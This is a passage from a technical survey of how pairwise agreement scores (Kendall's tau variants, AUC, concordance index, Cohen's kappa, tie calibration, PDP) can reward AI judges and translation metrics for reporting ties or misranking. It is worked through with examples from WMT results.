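The scores in the last section give each pair its own points and divide the total by a number that the judge cannot change, so the best verdict on one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs. Many benchmarks instead divide by a count that varies with the judge's ties, the labels, or both. Kendall introduced one such division in 1945 so that a score could still reach 1 when some items tie. Such a division can make a tie the best report on a pair even when the judge clearly favors one item.

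### Four versions of tau

Four versions of Kendall's tau have been in regular use for translation metrics. In the notation for counting agreement, they are

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tref)(C + D + Tjudge))

tau-10 = (C − D − Tjudge) / (C + D + Tjudge)

tau-13 = (C − D) / (C + D)

tau-14 = (C − D) / (C + D + Tjudge).

The numbers are the years in which the Workshop on Machine Translation adopted the last three. The workshop moved to tau-b in 2021, and researchers now use the same formula to evaluate AI judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates tau-b for each query and averages the results. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, uses it to compare rankings.

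C + D + Tjudge is the number of pairs with a strict label, and C + D + Tref is the number of pairs with a strict verdict. So tau-10 and tau-14 divide by the number of strict labels, tau-13 divides by the number of pairs where label and verdict are both strict, and tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the number of strict labels and the number of strict verdicts.

Suppose a judge compares three responses, a, b and c, and every label will be strict. The judge's probabilities are 60% that a beats b, 80% that b beats c, and 95% that a beats c, so the margins are .20, .60 and .90. If the judge honestly reports a > b > c, its expected C − D is the sum of the margins, 1.70. If it reports that a and b are tied, with both above c, the sum loses the .20 margin and its expected C − D is 1.50.

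| Score | a > b > c | a and b tied above c |
|---|---|---|
| tau-13 | 1.70 / 3 = .567 | 1.50 / 2 = .750 |
| tau-b | 1.70 / √(3 × 3) = .567 | 1.50 / √(2 × 3) = .612 |
| tau-14 | 1.70 / 3 = .567 | 1.50 / 3 = .500 |
| tau-10 | 1.70 / 3 = .567 | (1.50 − 1) / 3 = .167 |

All four scores give the honest ranking the same value. But tau-13 and tau-b reward the judge for abstaining on a and b, even though a is probably better by the judge's own estimate.

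### When a tie pays

Tau-10 and tau-14 divide by 3 here whatever the judge reports. They therefore act like the tie credits of 0 and 1/2 in the last section, and reporting a tie is never better than naming the likelier side.

Under tau-13, a judge's expected score is the average margin of its strict verdicts, or S / k for k verdicts whose margins add up to S. Dropping a pair with a below-average margin raises that score, so the judge does best by keeping only its surest pair. In the example, a judge that can report on each pair separately should answer only a against c, for an expected score of .900. A reward model cannot do this, because giving a and b equal scores and b and c equal scores would force a and c to have equal scores too. Its best expected score is .750.

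Tau-b has a milder version of the same incentive. If there are L strict labels, the judge expects S / √(kL). One more strict verdict, with margin m, changes this to (S + m) / √((k + 1)L), which is higher only if

m > S(√(1 + 1/k) − 1).

The bracket is close to 1/(2k), so the threshold is about half the average margin of the pairs already kept. With b and c settled against each other and a and c likewise, k is 2 and S is 1.50, and the threshold is .337. The judge would have to be 67% sure of a over b to gain by saying so, and it is only 60% sure. (The rule covers one verdict at a time. Two extra pairs can be worth adding together when neither is worth adding alone, because the threshold per pair falls as pairs are added.)

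Now suppose the test has thousands of pairs and the judge's margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the judge reports every lean, its expected result is .50 under all four scores. Under tau-b, its best strategy is to call a tie whenever its margin is below 1/3. That makes a third of the pairs ties and raises its expected score to .54. Under tau-13, its expected score approaches 1 as it calls ties on all but its surest pairs.

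The threshold also depends on the judge's margins on the other pairs. If the other two margins in the example are .60 and .90, as above, the judge should abstain on a and b. If they were .20 and .30, the threshold would fall to .11 and the judge should report a > b, even though its belief about a and b is the same. The fee for strict verdicts described earlier, by contrast, sets the same threshold for every pair. When a judge tuned on tau-b reports a tie, a reader can't tell how strong a preference the tie may hide without knowing how confident the judge was on the other pairs. Adding easy pairs to the test raises the average margin, and so raises the level of confidence below which the judge should abstain.

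### What happened at the translation workshop

The workshop's organizers encountered these incentives in practice. Until 2012 they counted a metric's tie on a strict label as a wrong ordering. Macháček and Bojar (2013), in *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*, thought this too harsh, since a metric that gives two translations equal scores disagrees with the human less than one that reverses their order. They removed the metric's ties from the calculation, which produced tau-13.

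A year later, Macháček and Bojar (2014) reversed the decision in *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* because a metric could inflate its tau-13 score by giving ties in the hard cases. Tau-14 puts those ties back in the denominator.

Macháček and Bojar also considered giving a metric credit for matching human ties: 1 for any match, −1 for opposite orderings, and 0 if only the metric or only the humans had a tie. This is the last section's half-credit rule for near misses, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so it rewards reporting a tie unless one translation has a probability above one half of being preferred. They noticed that a metric that gave every translation the same score would score the share of human comparisons that were ties, which would have made it one of the best metrics in the 2013 contest, and they rejected the idea.

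For most metrics of that time, the choice of formula made little difference. On translations into English in 2014, a metric called METEOR averaged .341 under the 2012 formula, .354 under tau-14 and .359 under tau-13. Tau-14 minus tau-10 equals the share of strictly labelled pairs on which the metric ties, so METEOR must have tied on only about 1.3% of them. Metrics that tie on most pairs came later, and they made the formulas disagree badly. Deutsch and colleagues ran tau-b and tau-10 on 18 metrics with English–German data from 2022, including a dummy metric that ties on every pair. Some of their results:

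| Metric | Pairs tied | tau-b (rank) | tau-10 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | .322 (1) | −.367 (15) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | .281 (2) | −.459 (16) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | .270 (4) | .381 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | .258 (5) | .366 (2) |
| Dummy metric | 100% | .000 (17) | −1.000 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 gets its scores by prompting GPT-4, and MaTESe marks errors in a translation and adds up their severity. Both produce only a few distinct scores, so they often give ties, whereas Metric-X and COMET-22 output fine-grained decimals. GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe rank in the top two under tau-b but near the bottom under tau-10.

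Breaking ties at random raises the low tau-10 scores without improving the metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues did this, MaTESe's tau-10 rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. GEMBA-GPT-3.5 rose from −0.344 to about the same level, while COMET-22, which had few ties to break, gained about 0.005. A coin flip adds no information about a translation, but it replaces a tie's certain −1 with an even chance of +1 or −1. On average, a metric whose ties are broken at random gets a tau-10 equal to its original tau-14. A developer who tunes a judge on tau-10 will therefore favour versions that pick a winner even if the honest report is "I cannot tell".

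None of the four scores gives a judge points for recognizing a tied label. In the example with six translations, four of them equally good, the metric that gave all six different scores gets 1.0 under tau-10, tau-13 and tau-14, because these versions skip pairs with tied labels. The metric that recognized the four equal translations but swapped the other two gets .78. Under tau-b, the two metrics get .77 and .78. Tau-b is better than the others here because a strict verdict enlarges its denominator even if the label is a tie.

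The "likely tie" from the last section, where the judge gives A 30%, a tie 68% and B 2%, shows the same difference. Tau-b weights this pair by its margin, .28. Tau-13 counts the pair only if the label is strict, and in that case the label has a 94% chance of favoring A. A judge scored by tau-13 should therefore treat this pair as one of its most certain, even though it gives a tie the highest probability.

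### Prompts that drop out of the average

Evaluators often calculate a separate tau for each prompt, or each source sentence in translation, and average the results. If the judge gives every response to a prompt the same score, tau-13 and tau-b are 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. According to Deutsch and colleagues, evaluators leave such prompts out of the average.

The tau-13 incentive also applies to whole prompts when prompts with all-tied scores are left out of the average. Suppose a judge expects a tau-b of .8, .6 and .1 on three prompts, for an average of .5. If it gives every response to the third prompt the same score, that prompt is dropped and its expected average rises to .7. A judge can raise its expected average by abstaining in this way on any prompt whose expected tau-b is below the average of the rest.

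A judge can benefit without knowing which prompts are hard. This helps explain why Metric-X got a higher average tau-b after Deutsch and colleagues rounded its scores into buckets. Translations of similar quality tended to get close scores and fall into the same bucket, which removed the difficult sentences from the average. Some of the gain may also come from the sentences that remained, since rounding creates ties on close pairs and tau-b rewards ties on pairs with a small margin.

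This can distort a ranking even when nobody intends it. MaTESe ranked second with an average over 773 sentences, and Metric-X ranked fourth with an average over 1,133. On the 773 sentences where MaTESe has a defined score, Metric-X does better, scoring .296 to MaTESe's .281. A developer who compared the published averages would have picked MaTESe, even though it does worse on the sentences where both metrics have defined scores.

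The problem is likely to be worse when each prompt has only a few responses. The scientific survey part of Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 164 documents on 41 topics, or four per topic, and a judge with a coarse scale can easily give all four the same mark. But their main metric is accuracy, which is defined whenever there are pairs to count. They also count refusals and inputs too long for the judge to read as wrong answers, so a judge can't raise its accuracy by failing to answer.

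Other evaluators report undefined scores as missing, as does *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of whether clearer marking instructions make AI judges agree with people. This is harmless while readers can see which scores are missing, but it creates an incentive to misreport once someone averages the remaining scores.

Counting an undefined score as 0 would be an obvious fix. Deutsch and colleagues decided against it because it would penalize a metric for tying when the human scores are also tied or nearly tied. The first half of this objection seems weak. If all the human scores for a sentence tie, tau-b is undefined for every metric, so a 0 lowers them all alike. The objection has some force when the human scores are nearly tied, but a metric that orders translations at random also has an expected score of 0 there, so 0 is a fair score for a metric that gives no order.

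One of the three later used this repair in a different score. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) pool the score differences between translations of the same sentence across all sentences, then calculate a single correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones. A metric whose differences are all 0 gets 0. They tested the score on metrics that were deliberately not given the translations. One of these is given only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. It came joint last of 26 metrics under the new score, but 13th under an ordinary correlation that also compares translations of different sentences.

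Setting undefined values to 0 removes the reward for abstaining on an entire prompt, but within a prompt, tau-b still rewards a tie on any pair whose margin is less than about half the average.

### When the labels set the denominator

Tau-10 and tau-14 divide by the number of strict labels. If the judge doesn't know that number in advance, this division can give a false ranking a higher expected score than an honest one, even though the judge can't influence the number. Byrne proves this for the area under the curve (*AUC*), a close relative of tau-14.

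Suppose each response is either correct or incorrect. The empirical AUC is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct response has the higher score, with half credit for equal scores. With n1 correct and n0 incorrect responses, there are n1 × n0 such pairs. These are also the only pairs with a strict label, so tau-14 is 2 × AUC − 1, and the same ranking is always best under both metrics.

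Byrne's counterexample has four items, which can stand for four responses to a math problem. Responses 1 and 2 give the same final answer, while 3 and 4 each give a different one. The judge thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the shared answer is correct, a 7/16 chance that only response 3 is correct and a 1/16 chance that only response 4 is. The honest ranking by probability puts 1 and 2 first, then 3, then 4, while the misreport moves 3 to the top.

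| Correct responses | Probability | AUC of honest ranking | AUC of misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

The misreport has a higher expected score because a pair is worth more in some outcomes than in others. If 1 and 2 are correct, there are four correct–incorrect pairs, each worth 1/4. If only 3 is correct, there are three such pairs, each worth 1/3. Ranking 1 above 3 is right with probability 1/2 and then earns 1/4, for an expected 6/48. Ranking 3 above 1 is right with probability 7/16 and then earns 1/3, for an expected 7/48. Ranking 3 above 2 also gains 1/48, so the two pairs account for the full difference of 2/48.

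The general proof follows the same logic. Let y be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let n1 and n0 be the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. For each response, take the number of responses ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The AUC is 1/2 plus half the sum of these differences, each multiplied by y / (n1 × n0). The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the ranking with the highest expected AUC orders the responses by the expected value of y / (n1 × n0). An honest ranking orders them by the expected value of y, which is the probability of being correct. AUC is proper for the honest order only if the two orders agree for every belief the judge might hold.

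The misreport scores higher only because of the division. Without it, the expected number of correctly ordered pairs is 2.44 for the honest ranking and 2.31 for the misreport, and Byrne shows that this raw count always rewards the honest order. Tau-14 has the same problem, with .292 for the honest ranking and .375 for the misreport. Tau-b, which takes a square root, still favours the misreport, but only by .290 to .286.

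Byrne gives two conditions under which AUC is proper again. One is that the number of correct responses is fixed and the judge knows it beforehand. AUC is then proper because every pair has the same weight in every outcome. He cites a prediction contest with 8,960 yes-or-no outcomes in which the organizers told competitors that exactly half were positive. A test with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt also meets this condition.

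The other condition is independence, meaning that learning whether one response is correct doesn't change the judge's beliefs about the rest. The comparison between two responses depends only on outcomes in which exactly one of them is correct. Under independence, the judge should expect the same mixture of correct and incorrect responses in the rest of the set whichever of the two is correct, so neither response's wins are worth more than the other's. Byrne considers full independence somewhat unrealistic and proves the result under a weaker condition. This condition holds, for example, if the responses are independent once the difficulty of the problem is known and the judge would rank them in the same order at every level of difficulty.

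The example Byrne calls "rather contrived" seems less so for AI judges, because sampling several answers to the same mathematics problem routinely produces groups of responses that share a final answer and so are right or wrong together. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by adding up C − D over all prompts and dividing once at the end, since in a large test the labels on any one prompt then barely affect the denominator. However, prompts with many strict labels then count for more.

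Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that AUC is unsuitable as an overall measure of performance. One reason is that it ignores calibration, as rank-based scores do. Another is an objection they repeat from the statistician David Hand. Every use of a forecast implies some tradeoff between false alarms and missed events. For calibrated forecasts, AUC averages over these tradeoffs with weights that depend on the forecasts themselves, so two forecasters with the same AUC may have been graded by different standards.

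### Tied predictions in the concordance index

Medical statisticians use a form of pairwise accuracy called the *concordance index*, which measures how well a model predicts which of two patients will have an event such as a heart attack first. White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, point out that the literature contains two definitions of the index, which agree only if the model never gives two patients the same risk.

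One definition starts from the outcome: given that patient 1 had the event first, how likely is it that the model gave patient 1 the higher risk? Tied predictions fail this test, so they count as errors. The other definition starts from the prediction: given that patient 1's risk was at least as high as patient 2's, how likely is it that patient 1 had the event first? A tied pair meets that condition in both directions, so it counts twice, once as right and once as wrong. With strict labels, the two definitions become

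C / (C + D + Tjudge) and (C + Tjudge) / (C + D + 2Tjudge).

For the three responses a, b and c, the honest ranking scores .783 under both definitions. If the judge reports a tie between a and b, its ranking scores .583 under the definition that starts from the outcome and .688 under the one that starts from the prediction. White and Rapsomaniki prefer to give half credit for a tied prediction, which makes the score .750. They think the choice matters because models that discriminate poorly may produce many ties.

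The difference is largest for a model that gives everyone the same risk, which scores 0 under the outcome-based definition and 1/2 under the prediction-based one. But even under the prediction-based definition, any model that does better than chance gains more from a strict prediction than from a tie. In a large test, the double counting acts like a tie credit of 1 minus the model's current score, so a model that scores .8 gets a tie credit of only .2.

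### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Judges that choose among A, B and tie can agree often merely because they favour the same label. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, compared eight AI judges on where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They warn that two judges who often answer "tie" can have high raw agreement even when they rarely pick out the same pairs. They therefore use Cohen's *kappa*, which averages .402 across pairs of judges when the advertisement is labelled as sponsored and .384 when it isn't.

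*AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several judges to confirm failures found by automated attacks on language models, gives the formula:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the observed share of matches. Pe is the share expected to match if the judge assigned labels at random, using each label as often as it does now. It equals the judge's frequency for each label times that label's frequency in the reference (its *base rate*), summed over all labels.

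A judge's verdict on a pair affects both numbers. In a test of N pairs, choosing a label adds P(label)/N to the expected Po and base rate/N to Pe. For small changes like these, kappa changes by

(change in Po − (1 − kappa) × change in Pe) / (1 − Pe).

The best label is therefore the one that maximizes

P(label) − (1 − kappa) × base rate.

Normalization penalizes reports of common labels, and the penalty is larger for a judge with a low kappa. The best report for a judge with a kappa of 1 is the most likely label, but for a judge with a kappa near 0 it is the label whose probability has risen furthest above its base rate, even if that label is still unlikely.

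Suppose a test has three kinds of pair, with beliefs again in the order (A, tie, B):

| Share of pairs | Belief | Most likely label | Best label under kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | (.05, .90, .05) | tie | tie |
| 20% | (.40, .50, .10) | tie | A |
| 20% | (.10, .50, .40) | tie | B |

If the beliefs are well calibrated, the base rates are .13 for A, .74 for a tie and .13 for B. A judge that always picks the most likely label picks "tie" for every pair. Its accuracy is 74%, but its Pe is also .74, so its kappa is 0. If it instead picks the more likely of A and B on the last two kinds of pair, its accuracy falls to 70% and its kappa rises to .40. At that kappa, on the second kind of pair, A is worth .40 − .60 × .13 = .32, even though it is less likely than a tie, which is worth only .50 − .60 × .74 = .06.

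For someone choosing between responses, this may be an improvement. A judge that answers "tie" to everything is useless, while the judge that scores better on kappa shows which response it favors. But kappa is not proper for the most likely label, and a verdict chosen to maximize it is hard to interpret on its own. The best verdict for the same belief can be "tie" in a test where ties are rare and "A" in a test where they are common. Improving the judge on other pairs can also change its best verdict on this pair.

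Researchers have mostly worried about a different effect of the same formula. When one label dominates, Pe approaches Po and kappa drops sharply, even if the raters agree on nearly everything. *AdversaBench* warns of this for attacks on a weak model, where most verdicts are the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* omits kappa from its validation results because one of its sets consists mostly of equivalent pairs. It reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

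These alternatives stabilize the number, but they also change the incentives. PABAK assumes that every label is equally likely by chance, so it is a rescaled accuracy and has the same incentives as accuracy. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks when one label dominates, so it rewards common labels, which kappa penalizes. In the example above, the judge that always says "tie" gets an AC1 of .71, and the judge that reports its leanings gets .60.

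## Turning close scores into ties with a fitted threshold

A judge that answers in words can output a tie directly. A reward model that returns long decimals almost never produces one, because two of its scores would have to match exactly. This lowers the model's score under acc_eq, the form of accuracy that gives a point for matching a tied label. In the English–German data where human scores tied on 53% of pairs, a model that never ties matches only 47% of the labels even if it orders every other pair correctly, while a model that gives every translation the same score matches 53%.

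Deutsch and colleagues proposed a remedy, *tie calibration*, in the same paper as acc_eq. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold, which the evaluator chooses after seeing the labels.

### Choosing the threshold

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, calculate the gap between the model's two scores.
2. Try zero and then each of these gaps as the threshold, counting a pair as tied if its gap is no larger than the threshold.
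3. Keep the threshold that gives the highest acc_eq, and report that value as the model's grade.

One threshold applies to all prompts, but each model gets its own. The grade is called *calibrated accuracy* below.

As an example, take two prompts with three responses each. Human raters give responses a, b and c marks of 4, 4 and 2, and the model scores them 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. For the other prompt, d, e and f get marks of 3, 3 and 1 and scores of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.66. The model orders all four strict pairs correctly but misses both ties. Raising the threshold turns the pairs into ties one at a time:

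| Threshold | Pair that becomes a tie | Its label | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 4 of 6 |
| 0.04 | d and f | d better | 3 of 6 |
| 0.05 | a and b | tie | 4 of 6 |
| 0.12 | d and e | tie | 5 of 6 |
| 0.16 | e and f | e better | 4 of 6 |
| 0.25 | b and c | b better | 3 of 6 |
| 0.30 | a and c | a better | 2 of 6 |

The evaluator picks 0.12, for a calibrated accuracy of 0.83. This threshold gains two ties and gives up one correct ordering, d over f.

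It also leaves d tied with both e and f, while e still counts as better than f. Similarly, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1, 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other. Labels that come from human marks can never form this pattern, because two responses that each have the same mark as a third also have the same mark as each other. When the threshold produces this pattern, at least one of the three pairs must therefore mismatch those labels. Labels from separate pairwise votes can form the pattern, since two differences that are too small to notice may add up to one that a rater does notice.

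### What the gaps come to mean

The evaluator sets the threshold after the model has scored the pairs, so the score gaps don't have to fit a threshold known in advance. Under acc_eq, a tie is the best verdict for a pair when a tied label is more likely than a preference for either side. In that case, the probability of the likelier side minus the probability of a tie is negative. In a large test, a model does best if every pair with a negative difference has a smaller score gap than every pair with a positive one.

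This can conflict badly with reporting the strength of a preference, as the three beliefs from the section on single pairs show:

| Pair and belief (A, tie, B) | Margin | Likelier side minus tie |
|---|---|---|
| Contested (.45, .10, .45) | 0 | .35 |
| Open (.40, .35, .25) | .15 | .05 |
| Likely tie (.30, .68, .02) | .28 | −.38 |

The two columns put the pairs in opposite orders. Suppose a large test has equal numbers of each kind. If a model's gaps equal its margins, no threshold gets it above about 38%, roughly what it would get by calling every pair a tie. If its gaps follow the last column, it gets 51%, but it has to report a large gap on the contested pairs, where it can't tell which response is better. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the strict labels has the same problem as the model that reports margins. Its gaps would be 0, 0.47 and 2.71, so as the threshold rises, the likely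 tie would be the last of the three to be called a tie.

The conflict disappears if a tied label becomes less likely as the margin grows. A single threshold can then separate the pairs that should be called ties from the rest, so a model loses nothing by reporting its margins. This pattern is plausible for translation marks, where similar translations often have the same number of errors. It is less plausible for chatbot votes if, as Tang and colleagues found, the difference between two chatbots' ratings barely predicts a draw.

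Calibrated accuracy can also change while the model's ranking stays the same. In the worked example, lowering the two worst scores, c and f, by 0.16 each keeps all six responses in the same order. The gap between d and f grows from 0.04 to 0.20, and a threshold of 0.12 now matches all six labels. A developer can therefore raise calibrated accuracy by widening or narrowing the gaps between scores, without improving the model's ability to tell which response is better.

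A judge with a coarse scale has fewer thresholds to choose from. Whole marks from 1 to 5 allow only five, from 0 to 4, and even a threshold of 0 leaves equal marks tied. Calibration can therefore only add ties, which helps a model that ties too rarely but not a judge that ties too often.

### The cost of fitting on the test data

The candidate thresholds include the largest score gap in the test, which ties every pair, so no model's calibrated accuracy can fall below the share of tied labels. In the 2022 English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues found that giving every output the same score earned a calibrated accuracy of 0.534, while the best metric earned 0.605. Without the 0.534 baseline, a reader could easily misjudge how much the metric contributes.

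*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports an even narrower range in part of the translation workshop's 2024 contest. On English–Spanish, metrics that gave the same score to every translation of a segment (a short passage of text) earned 0.680, and the best of the 26 metrics earned 0.689. BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, also earned 0.680, so no threshold made it visibly better than calling everything a tie. The translations were so good that most pairs had equal marks. The best system averaged 0.12 penalty points per segment, and a typical minor error adds 1 point.

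The narrow range also weakens the incentive to do well on these pairs. The final ranking averaged six results with equal weight, so going from giving every translation the same score to achieving the best result on single English–Spanish translations added only 0.0015 to a metric's average. Results for ranking whole translation systems in the same language ran from 0.359 to 0.838, so they could change the average about fifty times as much. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that different ranges can give some tasks more weight than others.

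Fitting the threshold also raises agreement by chance. Suppose the labels A, tie and B are equally common and a model's scores are random. Any threshold fixed in advance matches a third of the labels on average. A threshold fitted to 100 independent pairs matches about 39% of their labels, and one fitted to 10,000 pairs matches about 34%. The workshop has tens of thousands of pairs, so this effect is probably small there, although pairs that share a translation aren't independent. It could be large on a reward-model benchmark with a few hundred pairs.

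The fitted threshold also complicates significance tests. To test whether two metrics really differ, the workshop's organizers repeatedly swap random parts of the two metrics' results and check how often a difference as large as the real one appears. Strictly, each swap would require fitting a new threshold for each metric, which takes a lot of computation. The organizers instead fit each metric's threshold once, mark every pair as right or wrong, and swap those marks. This was a reasonable substitute in their experiments, though it ignores chance variation in the fitted thresholds.

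### Does a threshold carry over?

An evaluator could avoid rewarding luck by fitting the threshold on one year's data and testing it on another's. Deutsch and colleagues tried this. The thresholds carried over well for English–German but not for Chinese–English, where the share of tied labels changed from 23% to 41% between the two years.

Such a change matters because, under the condition derived earlier for acc_eq, even a judge with no lean should report a tie only if the chance of a tied label is above one in three. When 23% of labels are ties, few pairs meet this condition and the best threshold is close to zero. At 41%, many pairs meet it and the best threshold is much higher. The threshold therefore depends on how often the raters tied as well as on how the metric's scores behave.

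This supports fitting on the test data, at least for comparing metrics. Most metric developers never chose a tie threshold, and a threshold from another year's data could penalize a metric because the raters' habits had changed. Fitting gives every metric its own best threshold under the same rule. But someone who deploys a judge on new responses has no labels for fitting a threshold, so calibrated accuracy is closer to an upper limit on the agreement they will get than a forecast. A fairer estimate would use a threshold from separate data with a similar share of ties.

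### Metrics that see only part of the input

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues built three "sentinel" metrics to test how translation metrics are evaluated. The first takes only the source text as input, the second only the human reference translation, and the third only the translation being scored. None of them can measure whether a translation means the same as its source, so a high rank for a sentinel suggests the evaluation rewards something else.

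The two sentinels that are not given the translation give every translation of a segment the same score, and calibrated accuracy correctly ranks them joint last on the workshop's 2024 English–German data. But the sentinel that is given only the translation ranked 6th of 26, with 0.517, according to DiIanni and Deutsch. It beat COMET-22, which is given the source, the translation and the reference, and scored 0.482.

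DiIanni and Deutsch suspect that this sentinel mainly picks up fluency and style, and they trace its high rank to how accuracy counts small errors. The workshop's human marks add up penalties of 25 points for a translation too garbled to assess, 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. If two translations differ only by a misplaced comma, one still ranks above the other in the human marks, and a metric that scores them as tied loses as much accuracy as one that misses a major mistranslation.

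To test the explanation, they built artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly. Under calibrated accuracy, a metric's grade depended more on the number of errors in its category (rank correlation 0.66) than on their seriousness (0.30). So the evaluation gives developers a reason to build metrics that detect many small errors, even if those metrics miss a few serious ones.

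The sentinel's rank may still be partly deserved. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that human rankings of translation systems mostly reflect whichever varies more among those systems, accuracy of meaning or fluency. If all the systems convey the meaning but some translate more fluently, a metric that measures only fluency should do well. The balance differs a lot between the workshop's datasets, so one sentinel's rank on one dataset is weak evidence against a score. The experiment with artificial metrics is stronger evidence because it shows directly which errors the score rewards.

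### Correlating differences instead of counting verdicts

The correlation of score differences from the last section, which DiIanni and Deutsch call *Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), needs no threshold. For each pair, let x be the difference between the metric's scores and y the difference between the human marks. Every pair enters in both directions, so the differences average zero and the correlation over all pairs simplifies to

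PDP = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

For fixed human marks, PDP is highest when the metric's differences are proportional to the human ones. In a large test, the denominator hardly depends on how any one pair turns out, so a judge that is unsure of the marks does best with differences proportional to the ones it expects. PDP is therefore close to proper for the expected difference in marks, except that it does not fix the units. If y were coded as +1, 0 or −1, the best gap would be proportional to the margin, and the contested pair would get a gap of zero.

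The expected difference can favor the response that is less likely to win. In the earlier example, one response will get an 8 or a 3, and the other is certain to get a 7. PDP rewards a model for putting the second response one point ahead, while accuracy rewards it for putting the first ahead.

Under PDP, the sentinel that sees only the translation falls from 6th to 16th, and COMET-22 rises from 11th to 7th. The artificial metrics' grades now depend more on how serious the errors are (rank correlation 0.74) than on how many there are (0.40).

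DiIanni and Deutsch also graded two further rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. On English–German data from 2023, PDP ranked the human rounds 1st and 2nd, while calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th. They count this in PDP's favor because they assume people judge translations better than metrics do. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the human rounds should rank highest. A second rater makes random errors, so a metric that predicts the average rater well could match the first rater more closely than the second rater does.

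PDP's main weakness is its sensitivity to outliers. Suppose 625 pairs have a human difference of 1 point and one pair, a clean translation against a garbled one, has a difference of 25. A metric that gets only the garbled pair right and reports ties on the rest has a PDP of 0.71, the same as a metric that gets the 625 ordinary pairs exactly right and reports a tie on the garbled one. When DiIanni and Deutsch set one mark to an extreme value, PDP was less robust than calibrated accuracy, which gives every pair of translations of a segment the same weight. PDP was more robust when they added random noise to all the marks. They consider robustness to noise more important, because evaluators can find outliers by inspecting the data and limit them by capping extreme scores.

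A cap would protect the test from one strange mark, but it also changes which report is best. If marks can't go below −10, a translation that risks a −25 looks less bad on average than it is. The evaluator would have to decide how much serious failures should count for the intended use. For example, the risk of a garbled translation matters more to a hospital than to someone choosing between two polished drafts.

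### What the workshop uses

The workshop kept the ranking approach in 2024. Freitag and colleagues dropped Pearson correlation and used calibrated accuracy for single translations, because people use metrics to rank translations much more often than to estimate absolute quality. For example, a program may generate several translations of a sentence and keep the one with the highest metric score. This is a good reason to prefer a score based on rankings, but a weak reason to reward ties. The program has to keep one translation, and turning a small but real lead into a tie does not improve that choice.

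Calibrated accuracy remained the workshop's primary score in 2025. For 2026, the workshop lists three main subtasks: finding errors in a segment, predicting its quality score, and detecting segments with no errors (WMT, 2026). The third directly addresses a common source of ties, since two flawless translations get equal marks. A model can label both as error-free without having to bring their scores closer together.

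## Several responses at once: rankings, score scales and best-of-four tests

A reward model scores each response, and its verdicts on pairs follow from the scores. If response a scores above b and b above c, then a scores above c, so the verdicts always form a ranking. A judge that compares responses two at a time can instead prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and sometimes its information supports that cycle.

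### The ranking with the fewest expected disagreements

Under plain tau, a ranking's expected C − D is the sum, over all pairs, of the margin in favor of the response it ranks higher. The strict ranking with the largest sum also has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. John Kemeny proposed this rule in 1959 for combining several people's rankings into one, and the resulting ranking is still named after him.

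If some ranking agrees with the model's lean on every pair, it is the Kemeny ranking, because every margin then adds to its sum. Plain tau then rewards the model for reporting all its leans honestly. If the leans form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them.

Suppose a model thinks the reference ranking is equally likely to be a > b > c, b > c > a or c > a > b. Then a beats b with probability 2/3, b beats c with probability 2/3, and c beats a with probability 2/3. If the model reports a > b > c, it expects to match this share of the pairs:

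(2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/9.

The rankings b > c > a and c > a > b do as well as a > b > c, and the other three strict rankings get 4/9. Giving all three responses the same score earns 1/2 if ties get half credit. The model therefore does best by picking any of the three top rankings. If it picks a > b > c, it reports that a beats c, although it considers the opposite twice as likely. A judge that reports on each pair separately can follow its beliefs and expect 2/3.

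Requiring a ranking can also lower the tie credit at which reporting a tie improves the expected score. For a single pair judged with 2/3 confidence, the credit must exceed 2/3. Here, calling everything a tie improves the expected score once the credit exceeds 5/9.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, the Kemeny ranking contradicts only the smallest. Suppose a leads b by .50, b leads c by .30, and c leads a by .10. The best ranking is a > b > c, with a sum of .50 + .30 − .10 = .70. But if the test contained only a and c, the best report would rank c above a. A reward model scores each response without seeing the others, so it can't rank c above a in one test and below a in the other. Its best scores therefore depend on which responses the benchmark groups together.

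### A likely winner can be worth less

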